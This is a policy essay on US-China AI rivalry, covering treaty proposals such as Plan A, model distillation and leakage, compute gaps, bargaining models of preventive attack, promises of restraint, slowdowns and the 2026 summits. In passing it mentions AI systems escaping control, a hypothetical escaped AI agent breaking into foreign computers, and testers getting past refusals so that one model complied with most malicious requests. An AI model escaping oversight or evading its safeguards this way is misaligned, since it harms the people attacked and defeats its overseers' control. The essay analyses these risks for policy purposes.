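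Friedman thinks deliberately vulnerable infrastructure does not necessarily make relations stable. A country that expected to lose its data centres might try to seize or destroy its rival's first. Striking first would not help against the codes, because bombing the Chinese system that sends them would also shut down the American chips. Striking first might help against data centres in Mongolia or Canada, if the attacker could protect its own while destroying the other side's. The codes therefore seem less likely to provoke an attack, but they would work only if neither country could find a way around them.

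Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could host the computers instead, and that many would welcome the money and influence. He admits that a host would gain some power to destroy the computers on its soil, which would make negotiations harder.

Davidson suggests banning new data centres and chip factories instead, and letting software improve slowly. The two governments would then have no store of new chips to speed up a race, and could allow more chips later if they needed them. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but warns that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute also makes it easier to use safer but less efficient models. Davidson's version would leave the American lead in compute near ten to one, which would please Washington but give Beijing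 less protection.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo gives about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they adopt it, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

A reply on the project's behalf under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at around 50 per cent. Combined with the chance of adoption, this gives only a 2.5 to 10 per cent chance that the two countries make such a deal and keep it until 2040. If collapse is as likely as survival, the arrangements for destroying data centres matter as much as the agreement itself.

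The obvious objection for Washington is that the United States would be giving away its lead. Kokotajlo calls publishing the algorithms a serious concession to China, though he assumes Chinese intelligence already gets many of them from poorly protected American companies. American negotiators could ask for something in return, such as a larger guaranteed advantage in compute. He also thinks Americans have their own reasons to want a deal, because an AI system might escape control, a president or chief executive might use one to take over the country, or a frightened rival might start a war.

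Davidson also worries about what would happen if the agreement failed and nobody destroyed the data centres. China would then have the American algorithms, much more compute and a stronger industrial base. It might win the race that followed, and he fears this would lead to a global dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI taking over by more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship.

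Beijing may see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, longer than Asia Society's estimate of two to three, but lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, drones and industrial robots. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to prevent a decline it does not expect. Kokotajlo agrees that this would seriously weaken his case. He adds that the United States would want a deal more if China were catching up, because the side losing ground always has more to gain.

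Fear of falling behind is therefore a poor basis for an agreement, since it is unlikely to motivate both sides at once. Mowshowitz reports a related objection from several critics, that China would not accept permanent inferiority and the United States would not accept equality. He answers that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed. Fear of losing control of AI would be a better basis, since both governments could have it regardless of who was ahead. In July Kokotajlo thought Chinese leaders probably did not take that danger very seriously. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 suggests that some of them may be starting to take it more seriously.

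Smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. China cannot prove that it has declared all its chips if it does not know where they are. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling that neither government can track.

Cheating would remain possible. Kokotajlo's team worked out how China might hide a laboratory beneath a hydroelectric power station and supply it with smuggled chips. According to the reply under Mowshowitz's post, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of secretly matching the best human experts by 2040. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would gain by cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would still slow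 the Americans down. That is a good reason to expect China to try, though not to think it would succeed.

The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Adding a procedure would be hard because, with only two members, every vote could be a tie, and neither would want a third country to decide. Baruch's plan ran into the same difficulty when the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto.

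Kokotajlo replies that the authors discussed adding more rules and would welcome a better system. He thinks public research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even without one. That may be true of the danger from runaway AI, but it is less clear for the danger of war, because the plan would give each government a new way to cripple the other's economy and no agreed steps to take before using it.

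The AI Futures Project has tried out parts of the plan in war games. About ten of its roughly 100 games began with the United States and China already wanting such a deal, and these went better on average than the others. But in about two games, a new American administration abandoned the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The organisers assumed that both countries wanted a deal, so the games are not evidence of whether they would.

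Kokotajlo would now change the order of events and have the United States regulate its own companies before approaching China, perhaps by requiring them to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He estimates that this would slow American progress by a quarter to a half. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. There may also be little time to wait for a treaty. The deal in the story begins in 2029, but in July Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. The United States would lose a small part of its lead by starting at home, but Chinese officials could see the restraint for themselves before they had to promise anything.

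## What follows if leakage is simply tolerated?

Letting a rival copy the leader's technology requires no treaty, whereas Plan A would require two suspicious governments to sign an intrusive one and keep it for more than a decade. An American president would not have to defend to Congress a decision to give China technology, and Beijing would not have to trust an American promise. Chinese companies already learn a good deal from American models, so the policy would mostly mean making little effort to stop them.

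### Why a successful copier might not attack

Delaney gives this as one reason China might not sabotage American AI. An American superintelligence that arrived a week before a Chinese one would not bring American supremacy, because supremacy depends on how large the gap becomes. The gap might stay small if AI improved fairly slowly, or if China could keep stealing model weights deep into an intelligence explosion. Nobody would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China would have no need to attack.

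The second possibility would be difficult for Chinese spies to sustain during an intelligence explosion. Weights stolen in January could be obsolete by March, so China would have to keep stealing the newest ones just when American developers had the most reason to guard them. The argument is stronger if progress is slow, but a laggard that can catch up on its own hardly needs the leaks.

Delaney also lists advice for people who would rather see the threat of sabotage restrain both countries than see the United States race ahead. They could advise American laboratories not to aim for level 5 security, the highest level on RAND's scale, meant to keep out even the most capable states. Rivals could then see what the laboratories were building, and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would be less likely to turn to missiles. Delaney is collecting arguments and does not endorse them all.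 For people who would rather the United States race ahead, the same list recommends hardening the data centres.

The argument about visibility has some merit. Debs and Monteiro found that hidden investment makes a preventive attack more likely, and a Chinese government that could see inside American laboratories would know when a rumoured breakthrough had not happened, though it would also learn of real ones. But a laboratory cannot leave itself open to only one foreign intelligence service. The security weaknesses that let China observe a laboratory would also let it corrupt a training run, and might let in a criminal gang.

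The idea that spreading AI keeps anyone from monopolising its power is older than the debate about sabotage. Bostrom gave it an early academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which is about developers publishing their code and ideas promptly, as many then did, and not about theft. He argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in compute and data. More groups would have nearly the best AI, and a single group would be less likely to capture all the benefits. Elon Musk had given much the same reason for founding OpenAI.

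Bostrom also saw the danger of a close race that Emery-Xu and colleagues later modelled. A developer might need another six months to make a powerful system safe, or find that the safe version ran a hundred times slower. With competitors just behind, it would risk its lead by accepting either the delay or the slower system. More competitors would make it more likely that at least one went ahead without safeguards. He also didn't expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published designs might all have the same flaw, and so might a Chinese model and the American one it was copied from.

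### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese leaders have some reason to think they can keep up. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that until July 2026, American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models on one set of coding tests. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter model made by training K3 further (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model.

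*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time since a public closed model first scored as well as the open model on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a month had passed without a better open model. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

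Other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with the best American models in the spring. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open models with closed ones, wherever they come from. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a figure from the research group Epoch AI for cybersecurity alone.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
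|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open and closed models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first public closed model to match it, December 2026 | 93 days |

The longer lag in cybersecurity matters for any argument about war, because a country could be three months behind on a general index and considerably further behind in the skills its military cares about. Two government institutes, the British UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company's network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

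All these figures leave out models that nobody outside the developer has tested. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. This is a serious weakness in the case for toleration. A Chinese company can distil only a model that it can send questions to, but a government worried about a sudden American breakthrough fears a system still inside the laboratory, perhaps one already doing AI research. Distillation does much less to close the gap in these unreleased systems, which a rival has most reason to fear, than in the two countries' products.

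### The distillation dispute

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object that the six companies broke American developers' terms of use, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, to extract abilities the developers had restricted. They call this the core of the companies' strategy. That is a stronger claim than Chan made to Congress, which was that distillation was serious but that it did not explain Chinese progress.

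China's commerce ministry replied that month that distillation was a normal technique. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 was a copy and credits its own innovations in how it built and trained the model, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The column also cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence, because Moonshot produced this better model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Chinese laboratories had released little of note in the two months after those defences were strengthened, which sceptics took as an admission.

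That is weaker evidence than it looks. Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, the stage at which another model's answers are most useful. The innovations are not conclusive either, because a company can invent a more efficient design and still train the resulting model on another model's output.

On the other side, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor cyber results fit the accusation of copying. American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which may have left fewer answers to copy. But a shortage of compute or a lack of interest could also explain the results.

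The arguments for and against tolerating leakage both assume that distillation is important to Chinese AI progress. If Chinese laboratories would be nearly as good without it, tolerating it does little to reassure Beijing, and stopping it does little to protect the American lead. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, stopping it could quite quickly open the wide gap between the two countries that Washington wants and advocates of diffusion warn against.

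### Equal models and unequal compute

Delaney's own reply to the fast-follower argument is that China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has less compute. According to Epoch AI figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. With identical models and similar working methods, the United States could run about seven AI researchers for every one in China.

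Unequal compute is probably the strongest objection to relying on copied models. In the worked example, two states with identical models but very unequal compute could leave the laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning, which is too low to prevent an attack. A seven-to-one compute ratio has not led anyone to attack so far, but the ratio will matter more as AI systems take over the work of scientists, hackers and military planners.

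Some compute leaks too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic points to an American prosecution over servers worth $2.5 billion, and to a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. By comparison, American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Smuggling on this scale can keep a few Chinese laboratories near the frontier, but it cannot give China's economy or army as much AI as America's. A leading state that wanted equality would have to sell chips openly.

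### A leak comes with no promise

A leader that tolerates copying gets nothing in return. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard receives the leader's older discoveries only while it does no research of its own. A laggard that takes them without a deal can keep doing research. The leader also weakens any later offer, because Beijing would concede little in exchange for models that its companies can already imitate. Washington could still offer computer chips, which is a reason to be stricter about compute than about models if it hopes to make a deal one day.

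China would get no promise that the leaks would continue. A government can hardly announce that it is letting a rival steal from its companies, so Beijing could not tell a deliberate policy from poor security. Either could end with a new president or a better detection system. Soviet intelligence had the same problem with the atomic bomb, since it could not have planned on Theodore Hall offering to spy.

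Most signs in 2026 suggest that Washington wants the leaks to stop. Anthropic reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and that the full House voted 369 to 22 in January to control remote access to American chips. The Senate had not passed the remote-access bill by May, but the Commerce Department announced its own limits in November. Developers are also tightening their defences.

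Open publication is a more dependable channel for China than theft. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Two days later Ergo led the American open models, though Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best closed ones. But China already has a better open model than Ergo.

Even if a leak is reducing the risk of conflict today, uncertainty about whether it will continue can undo that benefit. In the worked example, a chance of just over one in four that the leader would cancel a transfer was enough to provoke an attack. Losing access to chips could quickly and sharply reduce a country's share of the world's AI computing capacity. Bogaart and colleagues find that the capacity added worldwide each year is about two and a half times the amount added the year before. At that rate, next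 year's additions would be about one and a half times everything installed so far. If China had 10 per cent of the total and then received no more, its share would fall to 4 per cent within a year, though production from Chinese factories would make the fall smaller.

Leakage could make matters worse if it ended abruptly. A laggard that relied on copying might have invested less in its own research and chips, and would then face the sudden decline that Powell's theory associates with war. Chinese investment in domestic chips suggests that Beijing is trying to avoid this dependence.

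### Who else gets the models

Several of the Chinese companies that the agencies accused of distillation also publish their models' weights, so whatever they learn from American models can reach anyone. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human help. They treat this as evidence that advanced hacking ability is spreading.

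Safeguards on these models have been weak. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Anthropic cites an earlier CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models, when testers used a common trick to get round refusals. Moonshot appears to have taken the criticism seriously, since China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that it deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks. But users can retrain an open model, and nobody can recall it. UK AISI, quoted by The Decoder, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

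Bostrom explains why the number of owners matters by imagining an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against. If many independent groups could make it, one of them would eventually release it, through an accident, a blackmail attempt or a war. A balance between two governments gives no protection against a group that has no territory to lose.

This objection is much stronger against some leaks than others. A Chinese military laboratory that stole American weights would want to keep them to itself, so the theft would add only one owner. Companies that distil models and then publish the weights spread the technology widely. Anthropic thought in May that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private, which would reduce the problem. Moonshot has published its best model since then, though. American companies publish weights too, so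 stopping distillation would not stop the spread.

The effect on other states is less clear. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. An open Chinese model gives Russia something to compete with, so if diffusion calms China, it should calm Russia a little too. But the model would also help Russia against its neighbours.

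### Anthropic's case for closing the channels

Anthropic's essay *2028* is the fullest recent argument against toleration, though the company competes with the laboratories it wants to hold back. It imagines two versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States has cut off illicit access to chips and models, which Anthropic thinks keeps Chinese laboratories close to the frontier. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match a system released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has done too little to stop this access. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster, in its army as well as its economy.

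To reach the first version, Anthropic wants more money to enforce the chip controls and tighter rules on foreign data centres and chip-making equipment. It also wants a law stating plainly that distillation attacks are illegal, and it wants developers and the government to share more information about them. It cites an estimate that with stronger controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

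The essay gives several reasons for wanting the lead. One is that the Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and better systems would let it repress people with fewer human enforcers. Another is military. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Party would have been the first to use a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself. Anthropic also shares Bostrom's worry about close races, in which companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

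Anthropic says that an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It does not discuss whether China might attack to prevent that advantage, and the best reply to the essay starts with that omission. An advantage can deter only once it exists, and a preventive attack would come before then. Anthropic's forecast also comes close to meeting all four of the conditions under which Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely. Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" soon, fast military uses, and a lead in compute that turns into a lasting lead in AI. A Chinese official who believed the essay would therefore have more reason to consider sabotage.

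Anthropic could reply that China has nuclear weapons, that Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, and that, as the essay says, the competition has no finish line. On that view, a two-year lead would improve American bargaining power without threatening China's survival. That is reasonable, but it makes the lead less valuable as well as less frightening. Anthropic cannot easily promise Americans an overwhelming advantage and also expect Beijing to see it as an ordinary commercial one.

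The answer identifies a risk that Anthropic omitted, more likely covert sabotage than missiles, but it does not show that Washington should leave the leaks alone. A laboratory that kept its security weak to calm China would also be easier to sabotage. Toleration would give Beijing little reassurance for the risks it brings, because the public models that Chinese companies distil are not the ones Beijing would most fear, and the compute gap would remain.

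Washington's speed in closing the channels may matter more than whether it closes them. Anthropic wants action within the year, before the opportunity passes. In the worked example, spreading the laggard's decline over four periods made peace possible, though only with large concessions. Washington could tighten security on model weights first, since that also keeps out criminals, and phase in stricter chip limits on a schedule that Beijing could see.

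## How does sharing compare with promises, slowdowns and threats?

Even if Washington closed every leak, it would still have other ways to keep China from attacking. It could promise not to use its advantage to crush China, it could slow its own AI development, or it could ensure that an attack would do China more harm than good. Each option would let the United States keep its models and know-how, but would have other drawbacks and might not reassure Beijing.

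### The laggard's choices

Suppose a government sees convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It must then decide how to respond, which some researchers call the rival AI deployment problem. It can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or try to stop the deployment with sanctions, sabotage or force. Sharing, promises and slowdowns all aim to make acceptance or agreement more attractive than force.

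States may be more likely to accept a loss of relative power than theories of preventive war imply. The Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution between 1989 and 1991 without a major war. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was about to get atomic weapons, or later thermonuclear ones. But the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 ended in war.

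Neither set of cases closely matches the situation with China. Britain gave way to a friendly democracy, and the Soviet Union could not have repaired its economy by going to war, whereas an attack on American data centres might delay what China feared. But most of Allison's wars happened before nuclear weapons existed. If China would acquiesce anyway, any concessions the leader makes to reassure it are wasted, which is a reason to prefer measures the leader can reverse.

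### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the use of AI to threaten another country's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to trample its adversaries even if it could, and would try to convince them of this in advance. They argue that this is in its own interest, since even a war it would probably win could be ruinous. The strategy has a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

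One paper describes two main obstacles to credible promises. The first is the power shift problem, in which today's penalties may look trivial later. The second is the type shift problem, in which peaceful leaders may leave office, or turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

The simplest way to back a promise is to make it in public, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments punish a cheat in later dealings, but an overwhelmingly powerful country might no longer need those dealings. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from trampling. If the two states would otherwise split the worked example's total prize of 10 evenly, an aggressive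 leader would gain 5 by taking the rest, so the penalty would have to be worth at least half of everything in dispute.

A sacrifice by the leader up front doesn't solve the problem, however large it is. A leader that plans to dominate its rival later has even more to gain from avoiding war now than a peaceful leader does, so it would make the same sacrifice and wait. Regular sacrifices fail for the same reason if the leader makes them whatever it does later. Similarly, giving China AI models proves little about American intentions, because an aggressive America might do the same to buy time. The gift reassures China only through what China can do with the models.

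Patell and Guest find more promise in collateral that the leader gets back by behaving well. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait for its return and then attack, or become so rich that the loss would not matter. Computer chips are better, because the United States could house many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. Plan A's data centres in places such as Mongolia would work similarly. The United States might still seize the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same moment as its main target, before the host could destroy the chips.

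A stronger kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. American AI systems might lack the ability to design decisive weapons, for example, or refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty even when a president asked. There are several difficulties:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably.
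- A model with no dangerous skills of its own might still contribute to research that led to new weapons.
- A model that respected the guarantee might help build a successor that did not.
- China would have to confirm both that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others.

To confirm this, China would have to see much of American AI development, including where the large data centres are and what they do. Inspectors might learn how to build better models. A very credible promise could therefore involve some of the diffusion it was meant to replace, at least until someone develops a way to check a model without revealing how it works.

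Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes and a larger say in any first strike. These rules would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for such weapons could also backfire by convincing China that the weapons were close.

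Other measures would be much harder to adopt. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or an American first strike could automatically cut power to important military data centres. The closest precedent is the UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

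Much depends on how certain China is of American dominance. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, reassurance may require both great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Doubt makes the task easier, as the worked example can show. Let q be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, and r the chance that it would then trample the laggard despite its promise. The laggard gets 5 if the leader leaves it alone and nothing if the leader tramples it, while a war now is worth 3. It keeps the peace if

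5 × (1 − q × r) ≥ 3,

that is, if q × r is no more than 40 per cent. Patell and Guest derive the equivalent limit for a leader that is certain to gain the advantage, where q is 1.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (q) | Highest chance of a broken promise (r) at which the laggard keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% or less | 100% |

If China thought the United States had only an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, a fairly weak promise of American restraint would be enough. And if China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to trust that promise only for those five years.

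### Slowing down

A slowdown would make the laggard's decline more gradual, and in bargaining theory the speed of a decline matters as much as its eventual size. Support for the idea grew quickly in 2026. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability arrives, whether in one country or everywhere. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

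There is agreement on the word "pacing" but confusion about what it means. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because a country that stopped completely might have to restart from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice or how a government would enforce it. An American slowdown could hardly reassure China until Americans had decided what they were slowing.

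The United States could begin a slowdown alone. It would delay the benefits of better AI and might lose part of its lead, though Lifland and colleagues expect China to slow down too, because it would have less to copy. Washington would therefore give up less than it would by sharing, but Beijing would also be less reassured, since the gap might barely close. China would mainly gain time, which it could use to protect its nuclear forces, build more chips or negotiate.

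A later president could end the slowdown. That is an advantage for Americans who worry about giving too much away, but it also gives Beijing a reason not to rely on the slowdown. The return to full speed could be sudden, and if American companies had kept buying chips during the slowdown, they could then race faster than before, as Davidson warned about Plan A.

A joint slowdown would be more durable, but the two countries would have to agree on who stays ahead. If both slowed down by the same proportion, the United States would keep its lead while the agreement lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They proposed a joint laboratory in 2025 and now want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal.

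Instead of making this threat, the United States could wait while China caught up, as the leading company does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would meet the Chinese objection without transferring anything. The United States would still lose its lead, but it could stop waiting if China misbehaved, whereas it could not take back model weights it had shared.

An agreement could also cover how the most advanced AI is used. Two governments might promise not to deploy a system until they had good evidence that it was safe, and decide in advance on its permitted uses. Medical research and clean energy would be easy to agree on. Fundamental physics would be harder, because it could lead to new weapons. Even preventing global catastrophes might cause disputes if it involved monitoring other countries. To enforce the agreement, large computing projects could require two electronic keys to start,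 one held by each government. Nobody has yet worked out whether such arrangements would be secure enough for rivals to trust.

### Threatening to cut China off

Throttling would mean restricting what China can get from the United States if China refused a deal. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, which is some evidence that economic pressure can work. Washington later left the agreement and brought sanctions back, so a country might doubt that complying will bring relief. China is also far larger and richer than Iran, and could restrict its own exports in response. American companies would lose business and would probably lobby against the policy.

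Chips are the obvious goods to restrict, but threatening to withhold them works only if losing them would hurt China. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China has been building up its own chip industry and has ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington lets it buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, China may need American chips later, but it is already preparing to manage without them. Selling China more chips now would make a later threat stronger, but it would also make China stronger in the meantime.

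More seriously, carrying out the threat could provoke the attack it was meant to avoid. In the worked example, the laggard attacks if it expects its chance of winning a later war to fall below 32 per cent, whether a breakthrough or an embargo causes the fall. Gradual restrictions would be safer, especially with clear terms for lifting them, but they would put less pressure on Beijing to sign.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the laggard threatens to sabotage any bid for dominance. The leader does not have to share its AI, but it gives up some freedom to develop AI and has to leave its data centres exposed to sabotage. It could protect them later, but this might look like the start of a bid for dominance.

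The leading state's nuclear threat already helps deter missile strikes on its data centres without a new agreement, but it does little to deter covert sabotage.

### What each would cost

| Approach | Main cost to the leader | Why the rival might not rely on it | Can the leader reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away weights or know-how | Bargaining power in later disputes | The leader may hold back its best work | No |
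| A promise backed by chips held abroad | Control over the chips | The chips may be worth little beside dominance | Yes, by giving them up |
| A slowdown at home | Delayed benefits and perhaps some of its lead | Secret research, or a new president | Yes, often quickly |
| Throttling | Lost trade and Chinese retaliation | The leader may not lift restrictions after a deal | Yes, but the rival may have found other suppliers |
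| Accepting MAIM | Exposure to sabotage | The leader may protect its data centres | Yes, though the change could provoke an attack |

The measures that are easiest to reverse are generally the least reassuring. Sharing is harder to reverse because the recipient can run a model whatever the next American president decides. It also works when the leading state's intentions are bad, which no voluntary promise is guaranteed to do.

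The leader can combine these approaches. In the example, sharing mainly lowers q, the chance of a decisive advantage, while a promise lowers r, the chance that the leader would use it to trample the laggard. A laggard that put both at 70 per cent would attack, because together they give a 49 per cent chance of disaster. The leader could prevent this by sharing enough to cut q to 55 per cent, by making a promise that cut r to 55 per cent, or by doing some of both to cut each to 63 per cent. A modest promise could therefore reduce the amount of technology the leader had to share.

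It makes sense to try the reversible measures first, while a decisive advantage is still doubtful and a weak promise is more likely to reassure. Their drawback is that the leader may discover too late that China was not convinced. Regular talks would help, because American officials could learn whether Beijing believed them. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy would also help with the type shift problem, since each meeting gives the other side new evidence about American intentions, but private assurances alone are easy to give and prove little.

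### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began discussing AI risks before 2026. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). AI was on the agenda again when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent had named two dangers for the leaders to consider, AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes control, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

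Hopes for a larger agreement rose before Xi's visit to Washington in September. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, however, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely and saw more room for cooperation on the worst risks. Trump had just rejected the technology leaders' calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The summit produced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Still, if an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese computers, a quick explanation over this channel might stop Beijing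 from treating the accident as an attack.

Trump did not extend cooperation to the technology itself. The day after the White House published the results, he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). This is the bargaining-power objection in its simplest form, and his position leaves little room for a joint laboratory or Plan A while he is president. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he also said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies.

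The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent, who gave the most specific account, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. This goes beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

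Even a pledge that both sides kept perfectly would not remove the fear of falling too far behind. It might prevent a war that a machine started by mistake, but a human president could still order an attack that American AI had made impossible to resist. In the example, the pledge therefore improves r only slightly and q not at all. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met.

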